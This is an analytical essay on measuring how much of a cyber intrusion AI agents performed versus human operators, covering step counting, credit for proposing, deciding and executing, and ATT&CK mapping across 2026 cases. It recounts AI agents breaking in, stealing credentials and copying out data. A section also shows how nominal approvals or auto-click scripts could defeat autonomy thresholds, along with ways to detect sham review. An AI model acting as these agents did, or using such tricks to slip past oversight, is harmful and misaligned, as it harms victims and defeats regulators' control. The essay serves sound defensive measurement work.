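If each day is one phase, each makes up 20 percent of the intrusion. Reconnaissance's share then triples, and the busiest day's share falls by more than half. However, the days are only a rough guide to phases. OpenAI's technical report describes agents copying out private files on 12 July, a day before the one that noze labels exfiltration (copying data out). *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, the security vendor's analysis by Hatagale, puts exfiltration at 56 actions, or 0.3 percent of the campaign, so a count of actions can give almost no weight to the part of an intrusion that victims fear most.

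The AI's share depends on the unit used to count steps once a person takes part. Suppose the same record also included an operator who sent the agents 1,000 messages, with some on each day. Each message would count as one action and one cluster, and the AI would get half credit for any day on which both the operator and the agents worked.

| Unit | AI's share, actual intrusion | AI's share, with the imaginary operator |
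|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100% | 95% |
| Clusters | 100% | 86% |
| Days | 100% | 50% |

In the Mexican case, if an analyst grouped Claude's commands into clusters averaging 2.8 commands but still counted each of the attacker's prompts separately, Claude's share of commands and prompts would fall from 83 to 64 percent. The analyst could defend that grouping because one prompt may express as much intention as several commands.

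### Failures and retries

The AI's share of steps depends on whether a step is any attempt, which measures activity, or only a successful one, which measures results. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the Hugging Face report as saying that most of the 17,600 actions "failed" and "went nowhere". Suppose an agent tries 50 passwords and one works, while the operator makes five decisions and carries out all of them. The AI's share is 50/55, or 91 percent, if every attempt counts, but 1/6, or 17 percent, if only successes do.

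Failed attempts can provide useful information, which is a reason to count them as steps. An agent that rules out one route can try another, and Hugging Face concluded that its intruders found a way through because they tested so many. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own test tasks because the results would help the other agents. Those actions helped the group even though they were failures under the test's rules.

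Some actions are difficult to classify. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent made every destructive call to the cloud service with a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out. A simulated deletion can still reveal whether the intruder has permission to delete. It is best to count it as a successful step in finding out about permissions, not as a destructive step.

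A reasonable rule is to count a retry as a new step only if the approach changes, as when an agent reads the error and tries something different. An agent that resends the same command after a lost connection has made no new choice, so the two attempts are one step. The rule has to apply to people as well, including an operator who rewords a prompt after the model refuses it.

### Parallel targets and loops

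OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers. If an operator had approved the break-in once and an agent had then carried it out on all 41, the AI's share would be 41/42, or 98 percent, if each worker counts as a step. It would be 1/2 if the whole operation counts as one step. Counting each worker is useful for questions about how far an intrusion spread. For questions about who worked out how to do it, counting the operation once is better, because the 41st break-in needed little beyond what was already worked out for the first.

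Agents can also repeat one another's work. OpenAI describes an agent that found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential files, and agents in separate test runs that later reproduced the technique. Each reproduction is a new action, but the first agent had already completed the sub-goal of finding a way to read the files. Readers can also confuse the number of targets with the number of repeated actions. noze writes that the intruders reached 181 devices enrolled in Hugging Face's private network, while Hatagale takes 181 to be the number of enrolments during the campaign.

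If every pass through a loop counts as a step, loops can outnumber all other steps. One agent wrote a script that ran on the compromised workers and checked for new instructions every five seconds. That is 17,280 checks a day for each worker, nearly as many as all the actions Hugging Face recovered. If all 41 workers had run the script for a full day, they would have made about 708,000 checks. Hugging Face's total evidently leaves out nearly all of these checks, and it should, because the agent made one decision to start the loop. A new step begins when the agent reads what the loop returned and chooses what to do about it.

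### Bundled commands and written reports

The first command that noze reports from the intruders' time in control of the third-party sandbox was a single line that checked which user account was running, printed a marker and listed the attached file systems. If each command counts as one action, a person who typed these three operations separately would score three actions for the same work, and the single line would score one. Splitting the line at its separators would make the counts equal, but this doesn't work for a program like the 17,000-line one in the Mexican case, which a single command can run.

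The number of steps in copying a file out also depends on how actions are grouped. In one case from OpenAI's report, agents downloaded a private archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public page. That could count as eight actions (one download, one encryption, one split and five uploads), four operations or one theft. The number of parts doesn't indicate how autonomous the agents were, so a count of four or one is more informative than eight.

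Reports and messages are harder to count because some steer the intrusion and others only describe it. On 10 July an agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials to the message board, where other agents could pick them up. Another agent, PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. If an operator's instructions to an agent count as steps, these assignments should too. Messages that nobody acted on could be left out, but identifying them means tracing messages through the transcripts, as Wijk and colleagues did for parts of their account.

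Whether to count the board's messages and files as steps can affect the result more than all the other choices. Adding these 70,000 items to the 17,600 recovered actions would make the record five times as large, and four-fifths of it would be communication. Many of the messages concerned other attempts to cheat on the test, so only some belong in a count of this intrusion. Investigators who work from files get yet another total. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 items that the agents had left in public repositories, each of which could have taken a single command or several hours' work to produce.

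### Pooling steps or averaging phases

An analyst who has counted the steps in each phase can combine them in two ways. Pooling adds up all the AI's steps and divides by all the steps, so that a phase with many steps has a large influence. Averaging works out F for each phase separately and takes the mean, so that every phase has the same influence. If phase p has A(p) AI steps and n(p) steps in total, and there are P phases, then

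Pooled F = Σ A(p) / Σ n(p)

Averaged F = (1/P) Σ A(p)/n(p)

The two methods can rank a pair of intrusions in opposite orders. In the invented example below, an agent scans the target in intrusion X, and the operator does most of the rest. In intrusion Y, the operator helps with the scanning and leaves most of the break-in and the theft to the agent.

| | Intrusion X: AI steps / all steps | Intrusion Y: AI steps / all steps |
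|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 980 / 1,000 (98%) | 60 / 100 (60%) |
| Break-in | 2 / 10 (20%) | 9 / 10 (90%) |
| Theft | 2 / 10 (20%) | 9 / 10 (90%) |
| Pooled | 984 / 1,020 (96%) | 78 / 120 (65%) |
| Averaged | 46% | 80% |

X looks far more autonomous than Y in the pooled figures, but only because scanning takes so many steps. Most people asked which agent can manage with less human help would choose Y, which also looks more autonomous by the average.

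Averaging across phases also limits how much an analyst can raise the result by splitting steps. However finely the analyst divides the scanning in X, that phase can't exceed 100 percent, so the average can't exceed 47 percent. But splitting the phase itself can still raise the average. If scanning became three phases (finding machines, identifying their software and looking for weaknesses), each with an AI share of 98 percent, the average for X would rise from 46 to 67 percent. Single steps also matter more in short phases, since one step in a ten-step phase moves that phase's share by ten percentage points.

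The two methods can give very different results even when an intrusion is nearly autonomous. If a person had carried out the 56 exfiltration actions at Hugging Face, the pooled AI share would have been 99.7 percent, but the average across five phases, with exfiltration as one of them, would have been 80 percent. Readers can calculate both figures if the investigator publishes the counts for each phase.

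### Writing the rule down

A counting rule must first define when the intrusion starts and ends. Dubach notes that Hugging Face corrected its account to distinguish the campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days the agents spent inside its systems. Starting the count on 11 July, when Dubach dates their entry, removes 4,914 actions, or 28 percent of the record, and raises 11 July's share of the counted actions from 44 to 60 percent. In an intrusion with a human operator, starting at entry would also leave out earlier human steps, such as choosing the target.

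The rule has to specify which records it covers and define a step in a way that fits both people and AI agents. One workable definition is "one attempt at a sub-goal, by a person or an AI, with a new attempt beginning whenever either changes the approach". By this definition, a loop is one step until someone acts on its output, and a bundle of commands with one purpose is one step regardless of its length. The definition doesn't settle whether work on several machines is one attempt or many, whether failed attempts count, which messages count, or how to combine the phases, so the rule must cover each of these separately. The analyst must also list the sub-goals before counting starts, or they could choose divisions that give the answer they prefer.

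Two analysts can test a rule for separating steps by applying it independently to the same few hundred log entries. They should compare their step boundaries as well as their totals, since both can count 80 steps and still disagree about most of them. If they disagree mainly about the agent's steps because those are harder to separate than the operator's, the step fraction will be less certain than you would expect from the total number of steps.

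## Who gets credit for a step

Analysts who agree on where every step begins and ends must still agree on who gets credit for each one, because several parties often contribute to the same step. For example, an agent may suggest breaking into a server, and after the operator agrees, a ready-made program breaks in and the agent reads the output to see whether it worked.

### Four roles in one step

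A step usually involves four roles: proposing it, deciding to take it, carrying it out and checking the result. One party can fill all four, as when an agent notices a login page, tries a password and reads the reply. In the invented sequence below, the agent and the operator share the roles.

| Step | Proposes | Decides | Carries out | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan the target's public machines | Operator | Operator | Agent | Agent |
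| 2. Write an exploit for a weak server | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| 3. Use the exploit to break in | Agent | Operator | Agent | Agent |
| 4. Phone an employee to get a login code | Agent | Operator | Operator | Agent |
| 5. Copy out the customer records | Agent | Operator | Agent | Operator |

The AI gets credit for four of the five steps (80 percent) if credit goes only to whoever carries out the step, but for just one (20 percent) if it goes only to whoever decides. If each of the four roles in a step counts for a quarter of the credit, the AI gets 65 percent because it fills 13 of the 20 roles.

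An analyst can also divide the credit unequally. Let F(r) be the AI's share of role r, and s(r) the part of each step's credit that goes to that role, with the four parts adding up to 1. Then

F = Σ s(r)F(r)

In the example, the AI's share is 20 percent for deciding and 80 percent for each of the other three roles, so F is between 20 and 80 percent however the analyst divides the credit. Publishing all four shares would let readers divide the credit themselves. The formula assumes that every step counts equally and has all four roles. If nobody checks a step's result, the analyst has to divide the credit for checking among the other roles.

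Which role to count depends on the question. The share of steps the AI carried out measures how much labour it replaced, while the share of decisions it made shows who was in control. The share of steps it proposed is the most useful for spotting an unskilled attacker who relies on the model's knowledge, because it includes advice that a count of typed commands leaves out.

### A person approves what the AI proposed

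The approval gates in the GTG-1002 campaign are the standard disputed case. The AI gets credit for the break-in if credit goes to whoever carries it out, but the human gets it if credit goes to whoever decides. With equal shares, the AI still gets 75 percent of the credit when a person approves every step and does nothing else. That seems too much if the person rejected half of the agent's proposals, and too little if they never read any. Rejected proposals don't appear in a list of completed steps, so the analyst should report them separately.

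An analyst can also count the approval twice. Suppose an agent proposes, carries out and checks a break-in that the operator approves. The AI's share is 75 percent if the approval is a role within the step, and 50 percent if the approval is a separate human step and the agent gets full credit for the break-in. An analyst who mistakenly counts it both ways gets 37.5 percent.

### One instruction and a thousand actions

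Some operators decide much in advance. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems and switched network addresses without human intervention.

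Suppose these agents issued 1,000 commands. If the prompt and the instructions count as two human steps, the AI's share is 1,000/1,002, or 99.8 percent. But if the attacker gets credit for every decision the instructions covered, the AI's share of the decisions could be close to zero.

The analyst can narrow this gap by reading the instructions. "If you find an open database, log in with these passwords" settles a decision in advance, while "collect as many credentials as you can" leaves nearly every decision to the agent. If the instructions fully settled 300 of the 1,000 commands, the AI's share of the decisions would be 70 percent. Investigators sometimes find files of instructions. Google found files with names like AGENTS.md and KNOWLEDGE.md on an exposed server used to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

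Operators can also change the instructions during an operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. In the group's phishing operation, the human stepped in mainly to modify the written skills that guided Claude Code. One such edit could shape hundreds of later actions, like the standing instructions in the Mexican case.

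### Why "not done by a human" doesn't mean "done by AI"

In 1988, a Cornell student named Robert Tappan Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*. The worm followed code that Morris had written, so neither a human nor an AI needed to act at each step. An analyst who calculated the AI's share as 100 percent minus the human share would wrongly credit AI with the whole attack.

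The analyst therefore needs a third category for ordinary automation, which means scripts, scanners and worms that act without a human at each step and without an AI model. Let T be the number of steps that ordinary automation carried out. Then

Share not done by humans = (A + T) / (A + H + T)

Share done by AI = A / (A + H + T)

For the Morris worm after its release, the share of steps not done by humans is 100 percent and the share done by AI is 0 percent. The formula A/(A + H) leaves out scripted steps (T), so it gives 0/0, which is undefined. In a mixed intrusion with 50 AI steps, 10 human steps and 140 scripted steps, AI and scripts together did 95 percent of the steps, but AI alone did only 25 percent. Leaving out the scripted steps raises the AI share to 83 percent.

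Extreme speed can be evidence that AI didn't perform a step. MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, points out in an article that language models are slow compared with ordinary code. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

The same article argues that attackers long ago automated much of the work of getting into networks, while people still did most of the work after that, gaining higher permissions and moving between machines. A high AI share of the scanning may therefore mean that AI has mostly replaced scripts, while a high share of the later steps more likely means that it has replaced people.

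### Automation and autonomy

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, borrows a related distinction from robotics between automation and autonomy. Automation means carrying out predefined tasks without human intervention, like a factory robot that repeats the same weld. Autonomy requires a system to perceive its surroundings, reason about uncertainty and adapt to situations its designers didn't program it for. A worm is automated rather than autonomous because, although it may have several ways into a machine, its author chose them all beforehand.

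Mayoral-Vilches sorts security systems into six levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. Level 0 involves no tools, and at Level 1 a person makes every decision and uses tools such as scanners. At Level 2 the AI helps plan and a person carries out the plan. Level 3 systems can complete attack sequences in well-defined situations but need people for unusual ones. Level 4 systems are meant to handle a whole security assessment with minimal human help. Level 5 systems would need no human under any conditions, and Mayoral-Vilches wrote in 2025 that none existed.

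A system cannot be Level 5 if a person can veto any of its actions, and it cannot be above Level 3 if it requires a person to click. One of the paper's examples is XBOW, an AI system for finding security flaws. It topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where companies pay people to report flaws, with 1,060 automatically generated findings. XBOW's security team reviewed its findings before submitting them, although its makers called the system fully autonomous.

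The levels don't fit criminal intrusions well. Levels 4 and 5 include repairing the weaknesses a system finds, which a criminal has little reason to do. The levels also describe a tool, while a step fraction describes what happened in one intrusion.

### Scanners and scaffolding

When an agent runs a ready-made scanner, the fairest rule is to credit the agent as we would a person. A person who starts a scan gets credit for scanning without having to send each probe by hand. The agent should get credit for choosing the scanner, starting it and reading the results. The scanner's own probes belong in T, or outside the count if each scan is one step.

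Who gets credit matters most when the software does an enormous amount of work. Anthropic describes a pipeline run on ten cloud machines by a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. The pipeline downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys using TruffleHog, a ready-made tool. Counting each app as an AI step would make all the other steps in the operation a negligible share of the total, even though ordinary software did the searching.

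Scaffolding is harder to classify because it can determine what happens next. If it always starts a password search after a scan, the operator made that decision when setting it up, but if a model reads the scan and picks the next task, the AI made it. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 used a lead AI agent to divide reconnaissance and later work into tasks and assign them to many other agents, so the AI should get credit for those decisions.

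It is less clear who gets credit for the steps in a July 2026 campaign against Taiwan's government. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the operator combined two open-source agent projects, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, and added "Bayesian decision engines" that could coordinate up to eight agents at once. A Bayesian program updates its estimates of what is likely to work as results come in. If the engines picked tasks by formula, those choices were ordinary automation, even though agents supplied the results. The engines would still meet Mayoral-Vilches's requirement that an autonomous system reason about uncertainty, so a system could be fairly autonomous without an AI model deciding what to do next.

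To test whether the scaffolding or the model chooses the next task, an analyst with a copy of the scaffolding could give it the same results with several different models. If the next task never changes, the scaffolding is probably choosing it.

### What "autonomous" meant in four 2026 cases

In September 2026, Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* described a ransomware attack in which a human attacker used AI to breach a company's network "autonomously". In the caption to its diagram, the same attacker sets the objectives and makes "consequential decisions". These descriptions are compatible if "autonomously" refers to carrying out the steps. The AI's share of the steps would then be close to 100 percent if credit goes to whoever carries out a step, and lower if it goes to whoever decides on it.

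Unit 42 identified more than 50 ATT&CK techniques but did not count the decisions. If each of 50 techniques was one step, the human made the decision for ten of them, and the agents filled every other role, the AI's share would be 100 percent by who carried out the step, 80 percent by who decided, and 95 percent if credit for each step were split equally among the roles.

The attack took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimated that human teams would normally need around two weeks. The difference shows how much the AI sped up the work but not who directed it, although one person can't have spent more than ten hours directing the live attack. Some of the evidence for AI use came from the attacker, who described the tools during ransom negotiations and had an obvious reason to sound formidable. Unit 42 also independently found signs of AI use, including simultaneous calls to several AI models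 and structured notes that agents passed to each other.

Google's reports seem to show a sudden increase in automation. In September, its Threat Intelligence Group had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security. In November, it reported that attackers had automated finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the evidence, a framework called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looks for the flaw that the update fixed, then writes and runs an exploit.

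The November finding covers part of an intrusion. If exploit_agent did three steps of a ten-step intrusion (finding the flaw, writing the exploit and running it) and nobody knew who did the other seven, the AI's share could be anywhere from 30 to 100 percent. The server also held stolen data and scripts for later stages, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not explicitly link the stolen data to an exploit the framework wrote. exploit_agent was labeled a "pilot" in a configuration file comment.

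Some coverage omitted this limit. TechRadar's headline, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, applied the finding to a whole attack. But in the same November report, Google predicted that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would emerge in the next three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

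The campaign against Taiwan had already prompted a similar dispute in August. Dream, the Israeli firm that discovered it, reported that AI agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records over four days. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) quotes Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, who believed it was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry instead described a "hybrid approach" that combined "conventional operations" with AI agents.

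"Conventional operations" could mean people typing commands or scripts running by themselves. Punto Informatico's *Agenti AI cinesi attaccano agenzie governative di Taiwan* renders the phrase as manual operations, which would mean people performed those steps. It also presents Dream's case as one of a series of attacks that the ministry confirmed, so "hybrid" may describe the series rather than this campaign.

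Two Russian security experts disagreed about what would make the attack fully autonomous, according to Inc. Russia. Alexander Gostev of Kaspersky thought the published evidence showed a high level of automation but didn't prove that humans were absent from every stage. The operator had probably chosen the target, prepared the infrastructure and written the task. Denis Kuvshinov of Positive Technologies cared more about whether a human made decisions after the launch, such as which weakness to exploit or which server to move to next.

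Kuvshinov's criterion is better for judging what the agents could do by themselves, and Gostev's is better for describing the whole operation. Dream reconstructed the campaign from an accidentally exposed archive of more than 160 megabytes. To apply Kuvshinov's criterion, that archive would have to contain every message the operator sent after the launch. Even then, it couldn't rule out decisions the operator made elsewhere.

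Anthropic's September report on several operations describes the human role more clearly. People were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing the results and making money from them. A count that covers only the steps from entry to theft leaves out choosing the target and selling the data or demanding a ransom.

The report also shows that a single figure for a whole group can be misleading. GTG-20006's operators made each targeting decision themselves, but scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud storage with no human involvement. Another group, GTG-50020, used both a human-directed testing loop and a pipeline that attacked web applications without supervision. Several of the most serious compromises in the report came from operations in which a human directed every step.

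### Other measures of human direction

A step fraction is easier to interpret alongside measures of how closely people supervised the agents. One is commands per prompt, which averaged 4.9 in the Mexican case. Another is human minutes, the time people spent reading, thinking and writing. A third is the longest stretch in which the agents kept working without new directions from a person.

Intrusions with the same step fraction can differ greatly in how closely the operator supervises the agents. In each of two hypothetical ten-hour intrusions, the agents issue 600 commands and the operator sends 12 messages. One operator sends a message every 50 minutes after reading the latest results, while the other sends all 12 in the first half-hour and then leaves.

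| Measure | Messages spread out | Messages at the start |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of commands and messages | 98% | 98% |
| Commands per prompt | 50 | 50 |
| Human minutes | 120 | 20 |
| Longest run without intervention | 50 minutes | 9.5 hours |

Commands per prompt is the easiest measure to calculate, but it depends on how the agent bundles its commands and how much the operator puts in each message. In Mandiant's six-hour case, a single prompt and a set of instructions would produce a very high ratio, though the instructions may have contained many decisions.

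Human minutes come closest to measuring supervision, but they are hard to observe. An operator who takes 40 minutes to answer an agent's question may have spent the time studying the results or been away from the keyboard. Minutes are also a poor measure of understanding. Anthropic found that criminals often gave Claude a general goal, such as making use of a stolen password, and left the details to it without necessarily understanding the systems they were attacking. Such an operator may provide less direction in ten minutes than an expert does in one.

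The longest run without intervention is the best evidence of independence, provided the agents do useful work during it, since an agent could spend two days repeating a failed command. Mayoral-Vilches likewise argues that true autonomy requires handling unforeseen problems without mandatory human approval, not just running for hours on a single goal. Analysts could report how many sub-goals the agents completed in the longest run as well as how long it lasted. They should also specify whether a person who watches silently, ready to stop the agents, counts as intervening.

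### How nominal approvals could defeat a threshold

If a rule restricted AI systems that exceeded a certain step fraction, people could lower the fraction by adding human steps that change nothing. Suppose that the threshold is t, written as a decimal, and that every approval counts as a human step. The number of extra approvals, n, needed to get below the threshold is

n > A/t − A − H

With 90 AI steps and five human ones, F is about 95 percent. Counting six more approvals as human steps lowers it to 89 percent (90/101), below a 90 percent threshold. At two seconds per click, those approvals would take the operator 12 seconds.

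A developer whose product might face restrictions would care whether an attack exceeds a regulatory threshold, though a criminal normally wouldn't. The developer could make the product ask for confirmation during tests, and a customer could later write a script that always clicks "yes". Mayoral-Vilches's levels are even easier to manipulate, because requiring a single click would lower a Level 5 system to Level 3 or below.

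Crediting the roles within a step separately makes some kinds of evasion harder. Suppose a human who approves a step fills only the deciding role, and the agent does everything else. To bring F below 90 percent, humans would have to approve more than 40 percent of the steps if the roles share credit equally, or more than 10 percent if only deciding counts. Under a rule that credits whoever carries out the step, approvals don't affect F. But the developer could have a person paste in the commands that the agent writes, and that person would get all the credit for those steps.

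A regulator would therefore need evidence that the reviews were real. Timing is the easiest check. A person reading 250 words a minute needs eight minutes for a 2,000-word finding, so an approval after three seconds is almost certainly a formality unless the reviewer had read the material earlier. The logs may also show whether the reviewer opened the finding, asked a question or changed the plan. It also matters what the software does when the reviewer doesn't answer, because the person doesn't really control the step if the agent goes ahead anyway after a minute.

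A reviewer's rejection rate helps show how much their review contributed, but a low rate doesn't prove that they didn't check, because the agent's proposals may have been good. If a reviewer approves all of 100 proposals, their underlying rejection rate is probably below 3 percent, because a reviewer with a rate of 3 percent would have only about a 5 percent chance of doing so. This assumes that the proposals are similar and that the reviewer judges each independently. For XBOW, the number of findings that the security team withheld would provide similar evidence about its review.

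A better test is to mix bad proposals, such as a request to scan a company outside the agreed scope, in with the ordinary ones. In an authorised security exercise, a regulator could plant 20 of these without warning the reviewer. A reviewer who approves 18 of them provides little control, however long they spend on each. Investigators can't run this test on a past criminal intrusion, but they can look for obvious mistakes by the agent, such as proposing the wrong target, and check whether the operator caught them.

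## Sorting an agent's actions into MITRE ATT&CK techniques

To compare the AI's share across intrusions, analysts need step names that mean the same thing in every report. ATT&CK supplies such names, so an analyst might list the techniques in an intrusion and calculate what share of them the AI performed. But someone still has to translate a log of commands into techniques, and people do this inconsistently. ATT&CK also has no technique for some of the most important decisions, such as which organisation to attack.

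### From a transcript to a count

The analyst splits the transcript into actions, works out the purpose of each, assigns it a technique, and then counts the distinct techniques. The extract below comes from an invented intrusion.

| Log entries | What happened | Who did it | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Checked 200 internal machines for open services | Agent | Network Service Discovery |
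| 1 | Listed the user accounts on a server | Agent | Account Discovery |
| 6 | Searched settings files for passwords | Agent | Unsecured Credentials |
| 3 | Logged in to a second server with one of those passwords | Agent | Valid Accounts, Remote Services or both |
| 1 | Told the agent to take the customer table | Operator | None |
| 1 | Copied the table and compressed it | Agent | Data from Information Repositories, Archive Collected Data or both |

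The agent made 211 of the 212 entries, or 99.5 percent. Those 211 entries map to between five and seven techniques, depending on how the analyst handles the two rows with a choice. The remaining entry, the operator's instruction, maps to none because ATT&CK has no technique for deciding what to steal. The AI's share of the techniques is therefore 100 percent. If the analyst counts the instruction as a step without a technique number, the share falls to between 83 percent (5/6) and 88 percent (7/8).

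Working out what an action was for involves some guesswork. An intruder who searches a folder may be looking for passwords (credential access in ATT&CK) or for documents to steal (collection). Transcripts help because agents often write down why they are doing something, which human intruders seldom do. But the stated reason can be misleading. Because GTG-1002's operators posed as a security firm, Claude's notes might describe the theft of a database as part of an authorised test.

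Sorting is also difficult because one action can fit several techniques. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) labelled 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports. Of the 1,281 sentences that described any technique, 40 percent described at least two, and one sentence described nine. In one example, a malicious document starts PowerShell, a Windows command tool, to download more malware. This action fits both Command and Scripting Interpreter (running commands or scripts) and Ingress Tool Transfer (bringing tools into the victim's network).

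Giving actions multiple labels changes the step fraction if one side's actions get more labels on average. Suppose an agent performs 20 actions with two labels each and an operator performs five with one label each. The AI's share is 80 percent of the actions but 89 percent of the labels (40/45). An agent that uses a command line could also get the Command and Scripting Interpreter label for nearly everything it does, so the analyst needs a rule for when to apply it.

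Counting by tactic requires another choice, because some techniques fall under several tactics. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study guide to the catalogue, lists Valid Accounts under initial access, persistence, privilege escalation and stealth. A single login with a stolen password could therefore count once or four times.

### Removing duplicates

One technique can also cover thousands of commands, and removing duplicates counts them as one step. This usually lowers the AI's share, since agents repeat themselves far more than human operators do. It also counts easy and very hard uses of a technique equally.

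The analyst has to decide what to do when the agent and the operator used the same technique. Let A be the number of distinct techniques the AI used, H the number humans used, and B the number that both used. The intrusion then has A + H − B distinct techniques, and the AI's share of them lies between two bounds:

(A − B) / (A + H − B) ≤ F ≤ A / (A + H − B)

The lower bound counts every shared technique as the humans', and the upper bound counts every one as the AI's. If the AI used 20 techniques and the humans used eight, including five that both used, F is between 65 and 87 percent. Splitting the shared techniques equally gives 76 percent. An analyst could instead count each shared technique once for the AI and once for the humans, which gives 20/28, or 71 percent.

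The result also depends on whether the analyst removes duplicates within each machine, each intrusion or a whole campaign. MITRE's entry for GTG-1002 has a single list of techniques for about thirty targets. It lists a technique the attackers used against one company the same way as one they used against all of them, so it may not describe any single intrusion.

### Anthropic's count of 832 accounts

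*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest public attempt to map AI misuse to ATT&CK. The three Anthropic researchers studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to map, produced a summary of each account's activity, and matched the techniques in the summaries to version 18 of ATT&CK. The count therefore omits any technique that the summaries left out, even if it appeared often in the transcripts.

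The study found 482 different techniques and sub-techniques and 13,873 items, which Guru and colleagues variously call observations, actions and observed techniques, although these are very different units. Each item is probably one technique in one account, with repeats removed, because the items average 16.7 per account and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. They can hardly be commands, because GTG-1002 alone sent Claude thousands of requests. Readers who took "actions" literally could conclude that the intrusion into Hugging Face, with 17,600 recovered actions, involved more activity than all 832 accounts together.

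The study can't show what fraction of an intrusion's steps AI performed, because it records only what people used AI for. A label also doesn't always mean that the AI performed the technique. For example, about 30 percent of the accounts have the label Process Injection because their users had AI write code that can hide inside a legitimate program. If a person later ran that code on a victim's computer, that person carried out the injection, and if nobody ran it, no injection took place.

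GTG-1002 received the maximum of 100 on Anthropic's risk score and used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of accounts rated medium risk used about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for roughly 7 percent of the variation in the scores. It is also a poor guide to skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

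Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's high score to how its agents linked techniques together. They describe Claude breaking into a public web server, collecting keys and other credentials from the systems behind it, and using those credentials to move through the victim's cloud network. A list of techniques would look the same if an operator had read the output after each stage and typed the next command, so it isn't evidence of autonomy unless it also records who performed each technique.

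### Recounting GTG-1002 from MITRE's entry

MITRE's public entry for the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, allows a rough count of this kind. In late August 2026 it had 26 rows, each with a technique or sub-technique and a sentence on how the attackers used it. The entry contains no percentages, so the shares below come from sorting the rows by who acts in each sentence. Another reader might sort a few differently.

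Claude clearly does the work in 21 of the rows. The operators do it in three, which cover running the servers that hosted their hacking tools, obtaining those tools and getting access to Claude Code. The remaining two rows are unclear. In the row for Valid Accounts, "the adversary" uses stolen credentials to log in to internal systems, with no mention of Claude. In the row for Exfiltration Over Web Service, Claude writes a report on the collected data and the operators approve it, but MITRE doesn't specify who then sent the data out.

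The lower end of each range below gives both unclear rows to the operators, and the upper end gives both to Claude.

| What is counted | Claude | Operators | Unclear | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 rows | 21 | 3 | 2 | 81–88% |
| Sub-techniques merged into 22 techniques | 18 | 2 | 2 | 82–91% |
| All rows except preparation (ATT&CK's "resource development" tactic) | 19 | 0 | 2 | 90–100% |
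| All rows and four human decisions | 21 | 7 | 2 | 70–77% |
| All rows, four human decisions and three AI behaviours | 24 | 7 | 2 | 73–79% |

The first range is close to Anthropic's 80 to 90 percent but only weakly supports it, because MITRE based the rows on Anthropic's own report. The agreement also disappears under other reasonable counting rules. For instance, all three of the operators' rows fall under preparation, so a count that leaves out that tactic has no row that clearly belongs to a human.

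The four human decisions are the choice of target and the operators' decisions about exploitation, the use of stolen credentials, and which data to take. None has an ATT&CK number. Adding them to the count lowers the AI's share by about 11 percentage points.

ATT&CK also has no technique IDs for some of what the AI did. Guru and colleagues name three of these behaviours: orchestrating the stages of an attack, deciding in real time where to go next, and working without human intervention. An analyst who counts the humans' decisions but not these behaviours treats the two sides unequally. Adding all three brings the AI's share back up slightly. It is debatable whether the third is a step, since it describes how the AI worked rather than something it did.

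Merging sub-techniques can also affect the count. Valid Accounts has a second row, for the sub-technique Local Accounts, in which Claude tests stolen credentials on the victim's devices. The table treats the merged technique as unclear. If Claude's part in that second row is enough to count the whole technique as Claude's, the lower end of the range rises from 82 to 86 percent.

Anthropic's June study provides evidence on both unclear rows. It describes Claude using stolen credentials to move through a victim's network, so the Valid Accounts row probably counts as Claude's. It describes the final download as human-directed, although the download went through the agent's tools. With all 26 rows included, the AI's share is 88 percent if the download counts as Claude's and 85 percent if it counts as the operator's.

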